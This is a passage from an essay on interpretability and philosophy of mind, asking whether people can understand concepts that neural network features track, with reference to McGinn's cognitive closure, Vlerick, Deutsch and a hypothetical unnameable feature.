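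Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if it could never form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a dog's mind is closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn argues that human minds are closed to the solutions of several old problems, including how the brain produces consciousness. He suggests that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that they cannot understand consciousness this way.

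A network's computation consists of simple elements that combine according to known rules, so McGinn's reason does not apply to how a network works. It could apply to what a feature tracks, if the world contains properties that people cannot analyze in this way and a network has learned to detect one.

Pierucci and colleagues draw a parallel with Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, in which he argues that objective knowledge of a bat can leave out what its experience is like. But a feature's content, as the working test defines it, does not involve experience. People could know exactly what a bat's echolocation detects without knowing how echolocating feels, so Nagel's argument gives little reason to think that people cannot grasp a feature's content.

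### Tools, formulas and the feeling of understanding

Vlerick accepts that the human mind has limits but denies that these limits make any truth unthinkable. He first objects that Fodor's argument confuses a way of representing something with the thing represented. Alien scientists might describe the world in ways that people could never follow, yet people might have their own way of describing the same facts. A bat finds a moth by its echo, and a person can find the same moth with a torch. Similarly, a person could understand what a feature in a network tracks without representing it as the network does.

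He also objects that these arguments assume a mind with help has the same limits as a mind on its own. Nobody can multiply two 20-digit numbers at a glance, but anyone who has learned the method can do it on paper. Notation, instruments and other people extend what a person can work out. Vlerick concludes only that having limits does not prove that some truths are beyond people, though some may be.

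Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two ways people can fail to understand something. They may be unable to produce a true theory of it, or they may have the theory but never find it intuitive. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn gives evidence only of the second. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as being, in a sense, in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture that, but physicists can still use the equations to make accurate predictions. A theory can also be easy to follow but false, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was.

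Mathematicians may increasingly have correct results before they understand them. Pierucci and colleagues discuss OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company announced in September 2026. The solution came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people could confirm that the proof was correct without first following it. Similarly, a researcher might find an exact formula for a feature without ever getting an intuitive sense of what it tracks.

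The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic view, that people can understand whatever can be understood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain it by analogy with computers. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can. On Deutsch's view, minds that can explain things are universal in a similar way, so a superhuman AI might think faster and remember more, but people could eventually understand all of its concepts.

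The analogy doesn't show that a person who can carry out a computation can also understand it. With enough paper, a person could do by hand every calculation a language model does. At one multiplication a second, they would need about 250 years to process a single token with a model of 8 billion weights. They would then know the exact activation of every feature but still have no idea what any of them stood for. Deutsch's claim therefore needs a separate argument, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the proof of explanatory universality to future work.

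The same example shows that whether a concept is graspable depends on which aids people may use. Every concept is graspable if they may use any aid, because they can always run the network and read off the answer, but much of modern science is ungraspable without aids. A reasonable standard is that the aids should give a person an account that is much shorter than the network and lets them predict new cases. The equations of quantum mechanics meet that standard, but 250 years of multiplication does not.

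### A feature that researchers can steer but not name

Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that shows where these positions differ. It responds strongly to certain mathematical proofs, passages of music and social interactions. Strengthening it changes the model's word choice, planning and attention, and suppressing it removes those effects. The pattern holds across many contexts, yet nobody can say what the examples have in common.

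Before treating this as a strange concept, researchers would have to rule out that their tools had combined several concepts into one feature. They could look for separate directions for the proofs, the music and the social interactions. If each direction had its own effect on the model and reappeared when they retrained their tools, the original feature would be a mixture of three things that people might be able to name. If every attempt to split the feature made its effects harder to predict, it would be a better candidate for a single concept.

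Researchers could then try to teach people the concept with examples and near misses, using the feature's activation to check their answers. The table shows what each position predicts and what would count against it.

| Position | Expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong explanatory optimism | With enough time and help, someone learns to predict the feature on new inputs | People keep failing, although the same methods teach them other difficult concepts |
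| The feature is a xeno-representation | Its effects stay stable while every label fails | A label works on new kinds of input, or the feature splits into parts that people can name |
| Davidson's argument | Researchers can make sense of the feature only against a background of familiar ones | Researchers show that a model's concepts are strange throughout, without translating any of them |
| Alien content | People learn the feature from examples or find a close substitute, even though no existing word matches | Nothing explains why the feature should count as having content |
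| Cognitive closure | Some features of this kind defeat every lesson, perhaps including this one | People learn feature after feature that had seemed hopeless |
| Understanding without intuition | Researchers find a short, accurate formula, even if it never feels natural | No account much shorter than the network predicts the feature |

Several of these positions could be right about the same feature. People might have no word for it, learn to predict it with a formula, and still never find the formula intuitive.

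*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a system's concepts for everyday objects will probably resemble human ones, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the properties people already use. It considers alien concepts more likely in theoretical fields such as physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their concepts, and in specialised tasks for which a system invents its own. A feature that responds to proofs is therefore a more promising place to look for alien concepts than one that responds to animals.

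### Why failing to name it proves so little

People can grasp a feature if even one person can be taught to understand it. So no number of failed lessons can prove that a feature is beyond human understanding, because a different person or a new lesson might succeed, perhaps with concepts nobody has invented yet.

The alternative would be a theory of the human mind that showed which concepts people can form. McGinn thinks the case for closure ideally needs such a theory, but he offers only a sketch and does not expect anyone to work one out in full. Fodor and Chomsky do not say which truths are out of reach. As Vlerick remarks, it is hard to see how anyone could show that people cannot form a particular true idea of the world.

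Failed attempts to teach people a feature can still make it more likely that no human can grasp it. Suppose the chance that a feature is ungraspable is 10% before anyone tries to teach it, and that a serious attempt to teach a graspable feature works 20% of the time. If ten independent attempts all fail, the chance rises to 51%. If such attempts work only 2% of the time, it rises to just 12%. Researchers could estimate the success rate by using the same method to teach concepts that people are known to be able to learn. For instance, they could find a direction that tracks entropy and test how many people who have never studied physics can learn the concept from the activations and examples alone. If hardly anyone did, a similar failure with the unnamed feature would be only weak evidence that humans can't grasp it.

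The attempts may not be independent either, because they can all fail for lack of the same idea. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and tries to explain how it works. Ten teachers might have done no better than one, since their students would have had no concept of an electric charge, a field or an equation. People did eventually learn how electronics works, but it took them centuries to develop these concepts first.
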